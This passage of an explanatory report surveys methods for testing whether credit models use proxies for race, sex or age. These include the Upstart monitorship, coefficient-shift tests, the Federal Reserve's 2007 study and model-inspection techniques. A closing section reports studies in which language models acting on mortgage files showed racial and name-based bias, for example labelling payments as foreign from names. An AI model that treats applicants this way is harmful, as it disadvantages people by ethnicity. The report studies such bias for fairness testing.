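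The most detailed public test of a real lender's inputs is in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) by Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that Upstart and two advocacy groups appointed to examine the company's model. The firm trained a penalized logistic regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict race and national origin from all of Upstart's inputs, and it added sex and age in a 2022 report. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive guesses that are right with the share of the group's members that the model finds, and which equals 1 when the model is perfect.

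| Class | Random guessing | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax concluded that the inputs were not strong predictors of race or sex but did predict age. The conclusion about age is hard to dispute. The conclusions about race and sex depend on how large a gain over random guessing counts as substantial. The reports give no cutoff, and the gain for sex was about 0.10. Gains in F1 are also harder to judge than gains in AUC, because the F1 score for random guessing depends on the sizes of the groups, while the AUC is 0.5 for every class. The race labels were themselves estimates from names and addresses. Logistic regression scored higher than the random forest each time, which suggests that combinations of variables added little, although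 a better-tuned forest might have found more.

The team also calculated the information value of each input. Every input scored below 0.1 for race and below the cutoff of 0.3 for sex. No single input was therefore a strong predictor on average, but information value, like the other averages, can be low even when one value of an input reveals a lot about the protected class. Military service would pass with a score of 0.22. A value held by 1% of men and 0.05% of women would score just 0.03, even though its Bayes factor is 20.

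Ranking Upstart's inputs by importance would have been misleading because many were nearly identical, and a classifier may rely on one of two near-copies and ignore the other. Relman Colfax therefore combined the inputs into uncorrelated weighted sums, called principal components, and removed the ones that best predicted race until the classifier did no better than guessing. It had to remove about 200, which it took as a sign that no component was a strong predictor. Having to remove so many also means that whatever information the inputs held about race was spread across many of them, so deleting a few inputs would not have removed it.

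A high AUC shows that the inputs jointly reveal the class and that a sufficiently flexible model could reconstruct it. The lender's model may not do so, because it is trained to predict default, and the patterns that reveal sex may not help with that. Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method could not determine whether Upstart's model was combining inputs into proxies internally.

A high AUC also does not show that the inputs lack legitimate value. In the Northside example, district predicts race with an AUC of 0.9 whether the defaults come from smaller family savings or from an employer closing. Credit files reveal age because they record how long people have held their accounts, which may matter for repayment in its own right. *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* (2020) takes a much stricter view, assuming that unbiased credit data should contain nothing that directly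 or indirectly reveals an applicant's gender or ethnicity. Almost any useful credit file would fail that standard, since income alone carries some information about both.

A low AUC is only weak evidence that the inputs don't reveal the protected class. The classifier may have been too simple or had too little data, and the AUC is an average, so it can hide a small group whose class is easy to predict. In the military example, the AUC is 0.55 even though the lender can be 91% sure of the sex of 110 applicants. A tester can check for such groups by applying Sharma's test to the classifier's prediction, as if it were another variable. If the 1% of applicants rated most likely to be women are nearly all women, the inputs reveal those applicants' sex, even if the classifier does poorly on everyone else.

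## Tests of where a variable's predictive power comes from

The two stories about Northside differ in whether district still predicts default among people of the same race. Measures of proxy capacity cannot detect this difference. Several other tests check for it, all based on the formula for omitted-variable bias.

### What leaving out the class does to a weight

Suppose that default depends on a variable x and a protected class z as follows:

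default = a + bx + cz + error

Default is 1 for borrowers who defaulted and 0 for the rest, and z is 1 for members of the protected class and 0 for everyone else. The error is unrelated to x and z. The weight b is the change in the default rate for each one-unit increase in x among people of the same class. The weight c is the difference in default rates between members of the class and other people with the same x.

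A lender that may not use z fits a line with x alone. The weight x then receives depends on the link between x and the class, which another line describes:

z = g + dx + remainder

Here d is the slope, and the remainder is uncorrelated with x. Putting this into the first equation gives

default = (a + cg) + (b + cd)x + (error + c × remainder)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with x, so ordinary least squares gives x a weight of b + cd. This weight is the sum of the variable's own effect, b, and a proxy effect, cd. The proxy effect is zero if the classes default equally often at the same x (c = 0) or if x does not predict class (d = 0). Tests of capacity measure something close to d but do not measure c.

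In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 past borrowers in each of two groups, A and B. The variable is whether a borrower had a prepaid phone, as 20% of group A and 80% of group B did. The default rate was 10% in group A and 20% in group B, both for borrowers with prepaid phones and for those without.

| Defaults | No prepaid phone | Prepaid phone |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
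| Group B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Both groups | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

A model that leaves out the group gives the phone a weight of 6 percentage points, and the formula gives the same result. The phone has no effect of its own, so b is 0, and the gap between the groups, c, is 0.10. Group B makes up 80% of the people with prepaid phones and 20% of the others, so d is 0.60. The proxy effect, cd, is therefore 0.06, which is the phone's whole weight.

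Now suppose that the default rate in each group is 4 points higher for people with prepaid phones, perhaps because people on tight budgets choose them. Phone users then default at a rate of 14% in group A and 24% in group B. In total, 220 of the 1,000 phone users default, compared with 120 of the 1,000 others, as before. The pooled gap is 10 points, of which 4 are the phone's own effect and 6 are the proxy effect.

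Whether this second phone variable counts as a proxy depends on how much of its weight must come from the class. It qualifies under Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" standard, but not under Hellman's stricter reading, which requires all of the weight to come from the class. Under the intermediate standard in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), disparate impact may arise if a variable's predictive power stems "primarily" from its role as a proxy. The phone variable would probably meet that standard, since six of its ten points come from the class.

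The two effects can also have opposite signs. If group B defaulted 5 points less often than group A at the same x, the proxy effect would be −3 points, and a model that left out the class would give the phone a weight of 1 point instead of 4, hiding most of a real signal.

### Comparing weights with and without the class

The most direct test is to fit the lender's model twice, first without the protected class and then with it, and compare the weights on the suspect variable. The difference between the weights is called the coefficient shift. In the first version of the phone example, adding the class lowers the weight from 6 points to 0. In the second version, the weight falls from 10 to 4. The model that includes the class is only for the test, not for lending decisions.

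The formula still holds when the model contains other variables. In that case, c is the gap between people of different classes who match on every variable in the model, and d measures how well x reveals the class among people who match on every variable except x. A variable that reveals race well by itself may therefore have little proxy effect in a model whose other variables already give the same information about race.

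In a logistic regression, adding the protected class can change a variable's weight even when the variable is not a proxy for the class. Suppose x is equally common in two groups of the same size, so it cannot stand in for either. In one group, 10% of borrowers without x default, compared with 25% of those with it. In the other, the rates are 50% and 75%. The odds of default are three times as high with x in each group, which gives a weight of 1.10 in log-odds. In the two groups combined, the default rates are 30% and 50%, which gives a weight of only 0.85. Adding the class would therefore raise the weight by 30%. Default rates are rarely this high in lending. If the rates without x were 5% and 10%, and x still tripled the odds, the weight would change by only about 1.5%. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing predicted risks instead of weights.

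*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* turns the coefficient shift into a formal test, building on a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. It flags a variable only if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original weight. The paper calls the 10% a researcher's judgment, which a tester should fix in advance. A percentage limit can catch a small proxy effect and miss a larger one. For example, a proxy effect of 0.1 points in a weight of 0.5 points is 20% of the weight and exceeds the limit, while a proxy effect of 0.9 points in a weight of 10 points is only 9% and passes, even though it moves predictions nine times as much.

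The paper's main contribution concerns statistical significance. The two weights come from the same data, so chance errors tend to push them in the same direction and largely cancel out in the difference. Testers commonly treat the weights as independent and add up their uncertainty, which overstates the standard error of the shift (the typical size of a chance error). In the first phone example, this method gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, when it is really about 1.2. A proxy effect of 3 points would therefore look like chance even though it is clearly significant.

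The paper applied both calculations to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Each quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and a Toyota Camry, and only the zip code varied. The protected attribute was whether at least half of a zip code's residents were non-white. The usual calculation flagged no insurers, but the corrected one found a significant shift for all 34, and the shift exceeded 10% for 16 of them.

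These results concern prices rather than default, so they cannot show whether a variable predicts default only because it reveals the group. Suppose a lender sets its interest rate purely by whether the applicant has a prepaid phone. The phone then explains the rate perfectly, so adding the group to a regression of the rate changes nothing, and the phone passes the test even if it predicts default only because it reveals the group. A shift in the Illinois data does show that prices vary with the racial make-up of zip codes in ways that the other variables in the regression do not explain.

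### Refitting the model within one group

A tester can also refit the model to members of a single group, then score everybody with it and check whose scores have changed. Race cannot influence the weights if everyone in the data has the same race. In the first version of the phone example, a model fitted only to group A would give the phone no weight.

This approach tests all the variables at once, so it also covers complex proxies. It works for tree-based models too, which have no single weight per variable to compare. But the model is fitted to only one group, so it has less data to learn from. If the phone predicted default in group B but not in group A, a model fitted to group A would miss that real signal, and the tester might mistake the phone for a proxy. Adding the class to the model uses everyone's data, but the simple form of this test assumes that each variable predicts default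 in the same way in every group. Both tests are worth doing because they have different weaknesses.

Fair Isaac, which developed the FICO score, made a rougher comparison with about 800,000 credit records. According to the Federal Reserve, it fitted one scorecard to people in zip codes where at least 70% of residents were Black or Hispanic, and another to the whole sample. Every factor that predicted default in one scorecard also predicted it in the other, and the factors' order of importance was similar. This is fairly weak evidence, because the company was assessing its own product and many people in such zip codes are neither Black nor Hispanic.

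### Upstart's proxy score

Upstart applies the within-group idea to one variable at a time. According to Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, the company measures how well a variable predicts default or early repayment, first among all applicants and then within a demographic group. It compares the two results to get a "normalized proxy score". A high score means the variable still predicts well within the group, so a low score signals a proxy.

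Upstart illustrates this with first names. James and Mary were the most common baby names of the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica those of the 1990s. If older people repaid less often, a model that used first names would learn to mark down James and Mary. Among people of the same age, the names would make no difference. (In the Federal Reserve's data, serious delinquency actually became less common after 40, but the test would work in either direction.)

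Upstart gives no formula, but the simplest version would divide the within-group result by the overall one, which gives 0 for the first phone variable and 0.4 for the second. Because the score does not depend on a particular model, it can flag a variable that the current model ignores but a later one might learn to use. It is also quick to compute, which matters to a lender with hundreds of variables.

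The choice of measure could cause false alarms. Suppose that people with prepaid phones default 4 percentage points more often and that the groups are otherwise equally risky. The phone variable's weight would be 4 points both overall and within each group, but its correlation with default would be about a fifth lower within the groups, because people in the same group differ less in what phone they have. A score based on correlation would wrongly treat that drop as evidence that the variable's predictive power comes partly from group membership.

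Testing variables one at a time also misses complex proxies. In the earlier example of two store cards, where anyone with exactly one card is a man, neither card would predict default on its own even if men and women defaulted at different rates, so the test would have no predictive power to trace. Upstart describes its own method but gives no results, leaving unclear how many variables the test removes and how often it is wrong. The company also estimates applicants' demographics from surname and location, so its within-group comparisons are approximate.

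### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

The most detailed public test of this kind is the Federal Reserve's, from 2007. In 2003 Congress had directed the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission to study whether credit scores and insurance scores harmed protected groups, and the Federal Reserve took the lead on lending. Some commenters wanted an audit of the scores in use. The Federal Reserve found this impractical and built its own model instead, because developers usually remove names and Social Security numbers from their data, which leaves no way to look up anyone's race.

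Its staff started with the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, which the credit bureau TransUnion drew in June 2003 and updated in December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied race, sex and date of birth for almost 80% of them. Before 1981 the agency's application form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so the staff had to estimate which of those applicants would have called themselves Hispanic, Asian or Native American.

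The model predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account, or worse, over the 18 months. An automatic procedure chose 19 of TransUnion's 312 ready-made variables and fitted separate scorecards to people with very few accounts, people with serious blemishes such as a debt in collection, and everyone else. The staff fitted the weights on about 200,000 people and converted the results to ranks from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest.

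The study's term for a proxy effect is "differential effect". A variable has one if its weight differs from the weight it would receive in a "demographically neutral environment", that is, if b + cd differs from b. *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a follow-up paper, describes the same worry, that a variable might predict default only as a surrogate for group membership and not within any group.

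To remove the influence of race, the staff refitted the weights twice, first using only non-Hispanic white people and then using everyone, with race included as a variable. They calculated scores from the second model as if everyone were the same race. They did much the same for sex and age. The table shows how average scores changed.

| What the refitted model removes | Group | Change in average score |
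|---|---|---|
| Race | Black people | +0.1 |
| Race | Recent immigrants | +0.3 |
| Sex | Every group | Rarely more than 0.25 either way |
| Age | Under 30 | −0.4 |
| Age | 62 or over | +1.5 |
| Age | Recent immigrants | −0.7 |

#### Race

The average score of Black people was 28.3 points below that of non-Hispanic white people, and removing race from the weights narrowed the gap by about 0.1 points. Scores changed by 5 points or more for only about 2% of all individuals. The staff also found only minor differences in the weights themselves, which a comparison of ranks could miss because ranks stay the same if every weight shrinks in proportion. They then repeated the selection of variables in race-neutral data to check whether a proxy effect had kept a useful variable out of the model, and found no sign that it had.

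The Federal Reserve attributes this result mainly to a lack of correlation, since no variable in the model had a correlation above 0.1 with any racial group. That explanation looks incomplete, because a gap of 28 points on a 100-point scale implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the score and being Black. The variables together were therefore more strongly correlated with race than any one of them was. Black borrowers also defaulted somewhat more often than others with similar scores, so race still had some predictive value once the score was known. A more likely reason for the result is that payment records predict default so strongly within each race that a small proxy effect hardly changes their weights.

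Dropping variables one at a time also changed the average score of most groups by a point or less. Such a small change is poor evidence that a variable is harmless, because credit variables overlap so much that when one is dropped, the others supply the same information, including any information about a protected class.

The number of open loans from finance companies had drawn public complaints as a variable. Its weight was virtually the same in the race-neutral models, and dropping it from a scorecard made the scores less accurate for every racial group, so by the study's definition it was not a proxy for race. Rice and Swesnik's *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring* (2013) describes how discrimination and segregation cut people of color off from mainstream lenders and left them with fringe lenders that charged much more. If expensive loans are harder to repay, having one will predict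 default among white borrowers as well as Black borrowers, and the variable will pass the test. The test cannot detect the injustice that determined who took out such loans, so somebody who defines proxies by past injustice has little reason to accept its result.

#### Sex

For sex, the staff fitted one model to men and another to women, and both gave nearly the same scores as the original. Several of the 312 variables had correlations above 0.2 with sex. All of these concerned department store or other retail accounts and had very little relation to default, so a model is unlikely to give them much weight. A test of capacity might therefore flag such a variable even though it has almost no predictive power to explain.

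#### Age and length of credit history

Age was the exception, and the change came mainly from one variable, the average age of a person's accounts. Its weights covered a wider range in the age-neutral models than in the original. On the scorecard for people without serious blemishes, the difference in log-odds between the account ages most typical of under-30s and over-62s was 0.72 in the follow-up paper's original model and about 0.97 once the model took account of age.

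Length of credit history, a stand-in for age, got too little weight because people over 62 repaid slightly worse than younger people whose files were otherwise the same. The formula's weights depend on that comparison, although older people have longer histories and mostly repay better overall. The proxy effect therefore worked against the variable's own effect, as in the phone example where the weight falls from 4 points to 1. Long histories earned too few points and short ones lost too few. This lowered older people's scores by 1.5 points on average, mostly among those whose scores were already good enough that their access to credit was unlikely to change.

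Deleting the variable would have further disadvantaged older people, because its weight was already too low. Deleting it would also have raised the average score of under-30s on that scorecard by 5.4 points and made the model less accurate. A lender that knew its borrowers' ages could instead keep the variable and use its age-neutral weight.

Recent immigrants received lower scores than their repayment justified, but the test does not count this disadvantage as a proxy effect. Their American credit files were short, like those of young people, but they repaid better than young people did. The age proxy helped them slightly by reducing the penalty for a short history. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent and utility payments, and credit records from their home countries, to their files.

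#### How far the results extend

The study covered only information in credit files, so it did not test income, schools or the other details that lenders take from application forms. About a fifth of the people in the sample had no credit score, and Black and young people were more likely to be among them. The staff could observe repayment only for people who had obtained credit, and only during fairly good economic times. Their sample was about a quarter of the size that score developers typically use, which limited them to three scorecards and may have hidden proxy effects in smaller segments. The finding on race is strong evidence about ordinary credit-bureau variables in 2003 and 2004, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of variables in some newer models.

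### Insurance scores and later studies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) studied the credit-based scores that car insurers use. It found that the scores predicted claims, and that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average and so probably paid more. The scores had little effect as a proxy for race or ethnicity. According to Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007), the scores remained strongly linked to claims after the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income.

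The FTC's data came from five insurers with 27% of the market, according to the trade publication insideARM. FTC Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the report because she distrusted the integrity of the data. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that other factors might explain the link between scores and claims. Controlling for race does not answer that objection, because a score could stand in for a customer's own income, and neighbourhood income is only a rough measure of that. But income is not a protected class, so a score that stood in for income within each race would not be a proxy for race in the FTC's sense.

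In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) adapted the Federal Reserve's method to a commercial score, VantageScore. Using 2010 data on about 500,000 consumers in North Carolina, they fitted a regression that reproduced most of the variation in the scores from credit records. They then refitted it using only consumers in 71 zip codes where at least 97% of mortgage applicants were white. For consumers in the zip codes with the most Black applicants, the original regression predicted an average score of 658.9 and the refitted one 658.7. They concluded that the credit variables are unlikely to be proxies for race.

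The evidence does not support that conclusion, because the outcome in these regressions is the score rather than default. VantageScore applies the same rules to everybody, so a regression that approximates those rules should give similar results in white zip codes and elsewhere, regardless of why the variables predict default. In the first phone example, the lender's model assigns a risk of 18% to people with prepaid phones and 12% to everyone else. Refitting those predictions within group A would produce the same 6-point gap, so the variable would pass the test even though it predicts default only as a proxy for group membership.

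No published study of the machine-learning models that lenders now use matches the scale of the Federal Reserve's study. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) argues that the available data are inadequate for such an analysis. A tester would need one file containing the lender's variables and the borrowers' later repayment and race, but lenders seldom have data on race outside the mortgage market.

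### What else the result depends on

A variable can be a proxy in one model but not in another that predicts the same outcome. Suppose that default in the first phone example really depends on savings. Borrowers with savings default 5% of the time, and those without default 25% of the time. A quarter of group A and three quarters of group B have no savings, which produces the original default rates of 10% and 20%. If phones are unrelated to savings within each group, a model that includes savings gives the phone no weight, and adding the group changes nothing. The gap c reflects differences between the groups that are not captured in the model. A lender with little data on its customers will therefore find more proxy effects than one with a lot of data on the same customers.

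Changing the population has a similar effect. If 40% of group A and 60% of group B had prepaid phones, d would be 0.20 and the proxy effect would be 2 points instead of 6. A lender's past decisions also shape its sample. If it had held group B to a stricter standard, so that approved borrowers from both groups defaulted equally often, its model would give the phone no weight and the test would find no proxy effect. The effect would appear once the lender relaxed the standard and refitted the model to the new borrowers, so a clean result for one version of the model may not hold for later ones.

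Errors in the data can also mislead the test, because a badly measured variable can lose weight when the protected class is added to the model even if what it was meant to measure is entirely relevant. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) shows that US lenders face more uncertainty about the default risk of historically under-served groups.

The tests are least reliable for the strongest proxies. If 1% of group A and 99% of group B had prepaid phones, with 1,000 people in each group, the comparison within groups would depend on the 10 people in group A who had one and the 10 in group B who did not. A few defaults among those 20 people could determine whether the phone looked like a pure proxy or a real predictor of default. If everyone in group B and no one in group A had a prepaid phone, no comparison within groups would be possible, and repayment data could not show whether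 the phone predicted default on its own or only because it identified the group.

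## Tests of whether a trained model relies on a proxy

A variable that reveals a protected class may have little effect on a lender's decisions, so a tester also has to examine the trained model. Some methods require white-box access (the ability to read the model's formula or trees), while others require only black-box access (the ability to submit applications and see the results).

### Finding a proxy among a model's parts

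Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program made up of smaller calculations and look for one that works as a proxy for a protected class.

1. Separate one part of the model from the rest. In a decision tree, the part could be a single split, such as "lives in Northside", or a whole branch.
2. Measure how strongly the part's result is associated with the protected class, and how much it influences the decision.
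3. Flag the part if both measurements reach levels chosen in advance.

The measure of association is

d = 1 − (H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)) / H(X, Z)

X is the part's result, Z is the class and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The score runs from 0, when X and Z are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. To measure influence, the tester replaces the part's result for one applicant with its result for another, picked at random, and keeps everything else the same. Influence is the probability that this changes the decision.

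Examining the parts of a model can reveal discrimination that isn't visible in its decisions. In an example adapted from research on proxies, a lender wants to avoid Black customers without leaving a racial gap in its offers. It offers loans to Southside residents who want to borrow and to Northside residents who don't, because most of the Northside residents it picks will decline. If half the people of each race in each district want to borrow, half the Black customers and half the white customers get offers, so the offers have no association with race. But the model's split on district has an association of 0.36 with race. Replacing a customer's district with that of a random customer changes the decision half the time, so the split has an influence of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes-or-no result that divides customers evenly.

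Datta and colleagues tried the method on a 1992 Japanese file on 125 consumer credit applicants, which includes an expert's lending rules. One rule, marked in a comment in the file as discriminating against women, denies credit to unmarried women without jobs. They removed sex from the data and trained a decision tree to see whether it would find a substitute. The whole tree had an association of 0.005 with sex and an influence of 0.25. For a complete model, influence is the chance that two random applicants get different decisions. The first split, on joblessness, had an association of 0.020.

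Both associations are tiny, and chance alone would often produce an association of 0.005 in a file of 125 people. The tree seems to have done little to reconstruct sex. Datta and colleagues add that a lender could perhaps justify considering joblessness anyway. They found a much clearer proxy in *Adult*, the 1994 census file, where they treated a predicted income above $50,000 as an approval. After they removed sex, the tree's first split was on household role, which was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the decisions.

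The method requires white-box access and a sample of people whose class the tester knows. It covers linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists, but not the large neural networks behind language models. It can miss a proxy made up of many separate parts that each have little influence. Because influence is an average, the method can also miss a branch that harms only a few people, such as unmarried women without jobs.

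Another weakness is that the result depends on how the model is written. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on what a model computes can meet four reasonable conditions: openly using the class counts as proxy use, using a perfect substitute for it also counts, adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference, and a model whose inputs are unrelated to the class passes. They therefore define proxy use by the model's written form, so a lender could hide a proxy by rewriting the model.

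### Searching linear models for weighted combinations

A linear model has no natural parts, because its terms can be added in any order. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore allow a part to include any fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The βs are the model's own weights. Association is the squared correlation between P and the class, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

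A test that checks only whole terms of a model can miss a proxy made from fractions of them. Suppose every man in a lender's data buys fuel one more time each month than he pays for parking, while every woman does both equally often. The model adds 1 point of risk for each fuel purchase and subtracts 2 for each parking payment. If half the applicants are men and the number of parking payments has a variance of 1, fuel purchases have an association of only 0.20 with sex, and parking payments have none. But the whole fuel term plus half the parking term equals 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, so this combination has an association of 1 with sex, and its influence is 0.20.

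To find such combinations, Yeom and colleagues set a minimum association and search by computer for the αs that give the greatest influence. The exact version of this search sometimes stops early. An approximate version is more reliable and never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms because it overstates influence, by a factor of about three or four in one of their tests.

The method was tested on policing data, not credit data. The first model tested imitated the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. Among 290,085 people, the search found only weak proxies for race. When it required an association with race of at least 0.01, the most influential combination of inputs had an influence of 0.88. Raising that minimum to 0.04 reduced the influence to 0.04, and raising it to 0.07 reduced it to zero. Much of this proxy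 use came from gang membership. The method lets a tester exempt a variable whose use seems justified, and with gang membership exempted, no remaining combination had an association as high as 0.033.

The second model predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, and its proxies were strong. The class variable was the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The highest association between any single input and this variable was 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time would have underestimated how much the model's formula revealed about race.

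Another combination in the same model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied far more than the predictions did. The model's other terms cancelled most of its effect. It is debatable whether a model "relies" on a proxy that the rest of its formula nearly cancels, so a high influence score needs a closer look.

The search requires the model's weights and a sample with known classes, and it detects only straight-line relationships. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. Even a threshold of 0.05 would miss some suspicious variables. In the earlier example where 91% of applicants with military service were men, service had a correlation of 0.20 with sex, which gives an association of only 0.04.

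Neither method shows why a part of the model predicts default. If a model uses only district, the measured association and influence are the same whether smaller family savings or a closed employer explains the defaults in Northside.

### Tracing a gap between groups to particular variables

Hurlin and colleagues first test whether approvals differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The comparison can cover all applicants, only applicants with similar risk profiles, or only those who went on to repay. If there is a gap, they give every applicant the same value of one variable, run the model again without refitting it, and repeat the test. They do this for each value the variable can take. If at least one value makes the gap statistically insignificant, they call the variable a "candidate variable".

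The tests were applied to six types of model fitted to the German credit data. With sex removed, most of the models passed, but a neural network did not. One decision tree passed, while a second failed nearly every test. The two trees differed only in the range of settings that the fitting procedure could try, such as how many levels of splits to allow. A gap between groups can therefore depend on technical choices made for reasons unrelated to sex.

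Six of the 14 variables in the tree that failed the test were candidates: the loan's duration and purpose, credit history, savings, the status of the borrower's bank account, and telephone. The telephone variable was only weakly linked to either sex or default, but when Hurlin and colleagues set it to "none" for everyone, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were treated alike) rose from 0.02 to 0.52. The variable records whether a telephone is registered in the borrower's own name, so it closely resembles the directory listing that Regulation B forbids US lenders to consider.

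These results illustrate the method but reveal little about sex, because Hurlin and colleagues relied on the old, mistaken meanings of the file's codes.

A candidate variable is also not necessarily a proxy. Setting an important variable to an extreme value can push almost all applicants to the same decision, which removes any gap between classes. For example, setting account status to one value led the tree to approve all the applicants. The method can also miss variables that duplicate each other, because when one is fixed, the other can still produce the gap. It works on any type of model and requires only black-box access, but the tester has to know each applicant's class.

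### Examining a single decision

The method of Sonna and Grastien, whose example of Yahya appeared earlier, examines a single applicant's decision by looking for a smallest set of facts that guarantees it. It starts with all the facts given to the model about the applicant and removes one at a time. After each removal, a logic program checks whether anyone who shares the remaining facts could get a different decision. If so, the method restores the fact.

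In one example, a small neural network approves a woman named Hawa on the basis of ten yes-or-no inputs. Anyone who matched her on four of them (age, account balance, length of last loan and wanting to buy a car) would also be approved, regardless of the other six, which include sex.

The next step is to check the explanation against rules about which people exist. If everyone who could fit an explanation belongs to the same class, the explanation works as a proxy for that class without mentioning it. A decision is biased if this is true of all its explanations, or if they mention the class openly. Yahya's explanation could apply only to a man, because under one of the rules no single woman borrows for a car. Sonna and Grastien then look for a comparable woman. A woman with the same age, savings and loan length who is not single would also be approved, so they call Yahya's decision biased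 but fair.

Their own example contradicts that rule, since Hawa is single and wants a car. More generally, the method is fragile because it requires rules without exceptions. The *Adult* dataset lists one woman as a husband, so "husband" would not count as a proxy for being a man.

This method requires more access than any of the others because the tester has to translate the entire model into logic. But if the rules are sound, the tester does not need to know the protected class of every past applicant. Sonna and Grastien have shown only that the method works for a few applicants and a very small model, while a lender's model might have hundreds of inputs with many possible values.

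### Separating flexibility from the ability to work out race

Replacing logistic regression with machine learning may widen the gap between groups for two reasons. The new model may be more flexible and so fit the real patterns in repayment more closely. It may also infer race from combinations of other variables. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call this second effect triangulation and use US mortgage data to separate it from the first.

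One test gives the models race as an input, because a model that already has race gains no accuracy by inferring it from other variables. In an invented example, a logistic regression without race has an AUC of 0.850. Adding race raises it to 0.852, and switching to a machine-learning model that also includes race raises it to 0.870. A tenth of the total gain of 0.020 comes from adding race. The rest comes from the machine-learning model's greater flexibility, since both of the last two models include race.

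Fuster and colleagues found that flexibility accounted for most of the difference between the old and new models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were still less likely than others to benefit from the change. In their summary for the economics site VoxEU, they report that if lenders acted on the new predictions, gaps in interest rates would widen, but disadvantaged groups would do better in approvals.

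The split between flexibility and knowledge of race is not exact. A logistic regression normally uses race only to add or subtract a fixed amount, while a machine-learning model could also learn that a high debt burden matters more for one race than another. Whether the gain from learning such differences counts as flexibility or as knowledge of race depends on whether the tester first changes the type of model or first adds race. Fuster and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters but say it does not alter their qualitative results.

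Their finding means that a wider gap after a switch to machine learning is poor evidence of a hidden proxy. But it doesn't rule out a proxy in any particular lender's model, because the comparison tests types of model fitted to national data. The comparison also requires borrowers' race and repayment records. It produces one result for all the inputs together, so it cannot identify which variables a model uses to infer race.

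### Language models that read applications

Tripathy and Buckmann note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) that language models usually predict default from tables of figures less accurately than established credit models do. They appeal to lenders because they can read text, such as bank statements or a letter explaining a missed payment. Text can contain an applicant's name, dialect, home town or church. A reviewer can't remove this information by deleting a column, and the dialect remains even if the lender removes the name.

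Testers can write pairs of applications that differ only in one possible proxy and compare the results. Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending out matching résumés under different names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the writing. A language model writes two versions of a loan application, one that clearly contains a chosen concept and one that clearly lacks it, with as few other changes as possible.

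A paired test requires only black-box access to the model. It needs no data on anyone's race because the tester supplies the cue. But it covers only the cues testers think to try, and some cues are hard to isolate. For example, rewriting a letter in another dialect may also change how educated the writer seems.

The most direct version of the test states the applicant's race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) did this with five language models acting as mortgage officers. When the application contained little other information, the racial gap in interest rates in three of the models was at least 13.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the gap Popick found in 2022 before adjusting for differences between borrowers. Fuller applications generally reduced the gap, but in four of the five models it still exceeded Popick's adjusted figure. This tests direct use of race, so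 a model could pass it and still use the applicant's name as a proxy for race.

*MortarBench* (2026), which tests language models on processing mortgage applications, found that names alone had a large effect. Seven models had to judge whether incoming payments from invented people, added to an applicant's bank statement, came from abroad. They labelled payments from people with English names as foreign only 15.7% of the time, but did so far more often for other names. Little except the name suggested a foreign source, since all the payments were described as ACH credits and ACH is the ordinary US network for bank transfers. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the bias only to about the level for Spanish and French names. The bias was even greater for invented company names translated into other languages, with an average gap of 64.9 percentage points.

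These errors could matter even if a language model never makes the lending decision. An applicant whose relatives have Chinese names might have to document more deposits, and a conventional credit model might later treat "foreign income" as an ordinary variable.

Other models show no clear gap in their decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and other details, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with names common among Black Americans and 27.3% of the others. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, so a true gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points is unlikely.

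Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside the model, which requires white-box access. The language model passes text through 48 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. At every layer, they calculated the average difference between the numbers for Black and white names. The difference grew through the layers and then almost disappeared in the last one.

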